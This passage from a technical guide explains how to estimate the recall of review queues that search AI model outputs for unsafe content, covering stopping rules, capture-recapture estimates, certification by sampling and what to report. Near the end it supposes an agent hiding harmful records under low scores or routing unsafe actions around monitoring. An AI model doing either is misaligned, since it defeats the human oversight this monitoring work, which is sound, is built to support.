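A point process model turns such a curve into a range for the number of unsafe outputs still to find. If 60 have been found and the model expects 20 more, the 95% upper limit is 28 more, so a cautious estimate of recall is 60 / 88, or 68%. If that is below the target, reviewers read another batch and the software fits the curve again. In this example, the extrapolation would be too low, because 40 unsafe outputs remain.

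Stevenson and Bin-Hezam compared four curves, including one that petroleum engineers use to predict the output of declining wells. With a strong ranking and a 90% recall target, this curve met the target on 27 of 30 medical reviews after an average of 15% of the documents had been read. In the three failures, the last relevant papers came after long runs of irrelevant ones. An overlooked kind of harm would produce the same pattern in a safety queue.

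The method also depends heavily on the quality of the ranking. Across 29 rankings that other research groups had submitted to a competition, the same curve reached the target only 35% of the time. The power law, a curve that falls more slowly, reached it 84% of the time but required reading 69% of the documents. A higher confidence setting does little to prevent the method from missing the target. On the strong ranking, raising the setting from 20% to 80% increased the success rate only from 87% to 90%, so the setting is not a probability of success.

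### Counting finds that several rankers share

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by checking how often they see the same animals again. Bron and colleagues applied this to document review with Chao's estimator. They used four classifiers and a random picker, each choosing documents to read and keeping its own list of finds. If many finds are on only one list, there are probably many more on none:

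estimated number missed = (finds on exactly one list)² / (2 × finds on exactly two lists)

In one simulated literature review of 2,481 documents, the five pickers had found 92 relevant papers after 500 readings. Forty were on exactly one list and 33 on exactly two, so the estimated number of missed papers was 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24, for a total of 116. The true total was 120, which was within the 95% interval of 103 to 145.

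Chao's estimator allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but it then gives only a lower bound. It also assumes that the pickers search independently. All four classifiers used the same kind of word counts, so all four could miss a harm that those counts don't capture. Only the random picker would be likely to find it, and one or two random finds would barely change the estimate.

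Bron and colleagues ran each method 2,820 times on 94 collections, with a recall target of 95%. The cautious versions used the pessimistic end of the interval, and the others used the best single estimate.

| Method | Documents read | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoStop, cautious | 74% | 98% | 89% |
| Chao, cautious | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Quant, cautious | 100% | 100% | 100% |
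| AutoStop, best estimate | 43% | 90% | 16% |
| Chao, best estimate | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Quant, best estimate | 82% | almost 100% | 100% |

The cautious version of Quant has a perfect record only because it never ended a review before reviewers had read everything, which makes the record worthless. It overestimated how many relevant documents remained, whereas on the hard news topics it underestimated the number. The cautious Chao rule looks like the best trade-off if missing the target in three reviews out of ten is acceptable, which it probably isn't for severe harms.

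### Certification by sampling

A team that needs a statistical guarantee can test the ranking with a random sample of unsafe outputs. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes the method. One group of reviewers reads random outputs until it has found a set number of unsafe ones. The main reviewers then work through the ranked queue without knowing which outputs those are, and stop once they have found enough of the sampled unsafe outputs.

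Suppose the target is 80% recall with 95% confidence, and the hidden set has 14 unsafe outputs. The main reviewers must find all 14 to show that they met the target. If they had found less than 80% of all unsafe outputs, the chance that they had found all 14 would be below 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. With a larger hidden set, they can miss some and still show that they met the target.

| Unsafe outputs in the hidden set | Number the reviewers must reach | Random readings needed at a 1% base rate |
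|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | about 1,400 |
| 22 | 21 | about 2,200 |
| 50 | 45 | about 5,000 |

This guarantee only requires the labels in the random sample to be correct, regardless of calibration or the shape of the ranking. But even the smallest set would take 70 hours to assemble, nearly three times the team's review budget. At a base rate of one in 100,000, assembling it would mean reading 1.4 million randomly sampled outputs.

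The smallest hidden set can also require more reviewing than a larger one. In simulations by Lewis and colleagues, the worst of 100 trials on one news topic took 14 times as much reviewing with 14 hidden documents as with 30. When reviewers must reach every hidden document, a single very low-ranked document can keep them reading almost to the end. One labelling error can have the same effect, because a safe output wrongly included in the hidden set will probably rank near the bottom.

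The team also has to choose the set and the stopping point in advance. A common alternative is to stop when the queue seems exhausted, read a random sample of what remains, and resume if the sample contains anything relevant. With 40 unsafe outputs among 9,500, a sample of 600 has a 7% chance of containing none. If about 40 remained each time, a team that took up to five samples would have a 32% chance of stopping because one contained no unsafe outputs. Any rule that checks an estimate repeatedly and stops at the first good result tends to stop on an estimate that is too good by chance, which may help explain the poor results of AutoStop and Chao without the cautious margin.

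A team reading outputs to settle a question may not need a recall target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the cost of more reading against how much it is expected to improve the resulting decision. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes methods that stop the review once reviewers have the information they need, and reports comparable results in medical reviews from substantially fewer documents. For example, ten confirmed password leaks may be enough to justify withdrawing a model. But if the team has to warn every affected user, it still needs to find the other leaks.

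### New outputs, new models and hidden material

These stopping rules normally apply to a fixed collection, but a deployed model keeps adding to the pool. Lewis and colleagues leave growing collections to future work. A practical solution is to close the pool at the end of each week and audit each week's pool separately. If reviewers found 60 unsafe outputs in the queue and 2 in an audit of 600 in each of four similar weeks, the combined estimate of recall would still be 65%, but the interval would narrow to between 49% and 81%. Combining the weeks would be misleading if the team released a new model halfway through, because a sharp fall in recall might not show in the average.

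A new model can make Quant's calibration and the curve in a point-process model inaccurate, and the old labels would not reveal the error. It can also produce a harm that none of the rankers behind Chao's estimate recognises. A hidden set drawn from the old model's outputs would contain no examples of that harm, so the team would have to draw a new set. A random audit of the new model's outputs is valid from the first day, though it may be too small to reveal much.

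Deliberate concealment causes similar failures. If an agent writes harmful records that get very low scores, Quant counts them as almost certainly safe, and the extrapolated curve may fall to nearly zero before reviewers reach them. A random audit can still pick them, but it fails if the reviewer can't recognise the harm or if the records never entered the pool.

Missing records lower recall further. At 75% coverage, the low end of METR's range for OpenAI's agent traffic, a team that found 65% of the unsafe outputs in its pool would have found 49% of all unsafe outputs, assuming they were equally common in the unrecorded traffic. If an agent chose unmonitored routes for its unsafe actions, the percentage would be lower, and sampling the pool could not show how much lower.

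### What to report for a queue

A report on the queue should give recall with its interval and the counts used to estimate it, for example "65%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 94%, based on 60 finds in the queue and 2 in 600 random readings". It should also state the period, the model version, the review policy and the share of traffic that the pool covered. Without the interval, managers might read a change from 65% to 70% the following month as progress when it could easily be due to chance.

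Recall for one type of harm can differ greatly from overall recall. Suppose 50 of the 60 finds are rude answers and 10 are dosing errors, while both audit finds are dosing errors. Estimated recall for dosing errors is then only 24%, with an interval from 8% to about 70%. The audit found no rude answers, so recall for rudeness is probably at least 51%. The team should report an upper limit for every severe harm it looked for, including those it did not find. An audit of 600 outputs that finds no leaked passwords is still compatible with up to 48 leaks among the unread outputs.

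A measure of time to review should include the outputs that nobody reached as well as those that reviewers read. If reviewers saw 48 of the 60 known unsafe outputs within a day, that is 80% of the ones they found but only about 52% of the estimated 92 in the pool. The average waiting time for reviewed outputs would not show this difference. Separate figures for each severity level would show whether dangerous cases waited behind mild ones.

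The report should give the rate at which reviewers gave an output the same label on a second reading, with separate figures for outputs they first labeled unsafe and safe. If 5 of 25 "unsafe" labels changed and none of 25 "safe" labels did, the overall rate of change would be only 10%, even though a fifth of the "unsafe" labels had changed. If the 60 finds were equally doubtful, 12 of them would need another reading before the team could rely on its recall figure.
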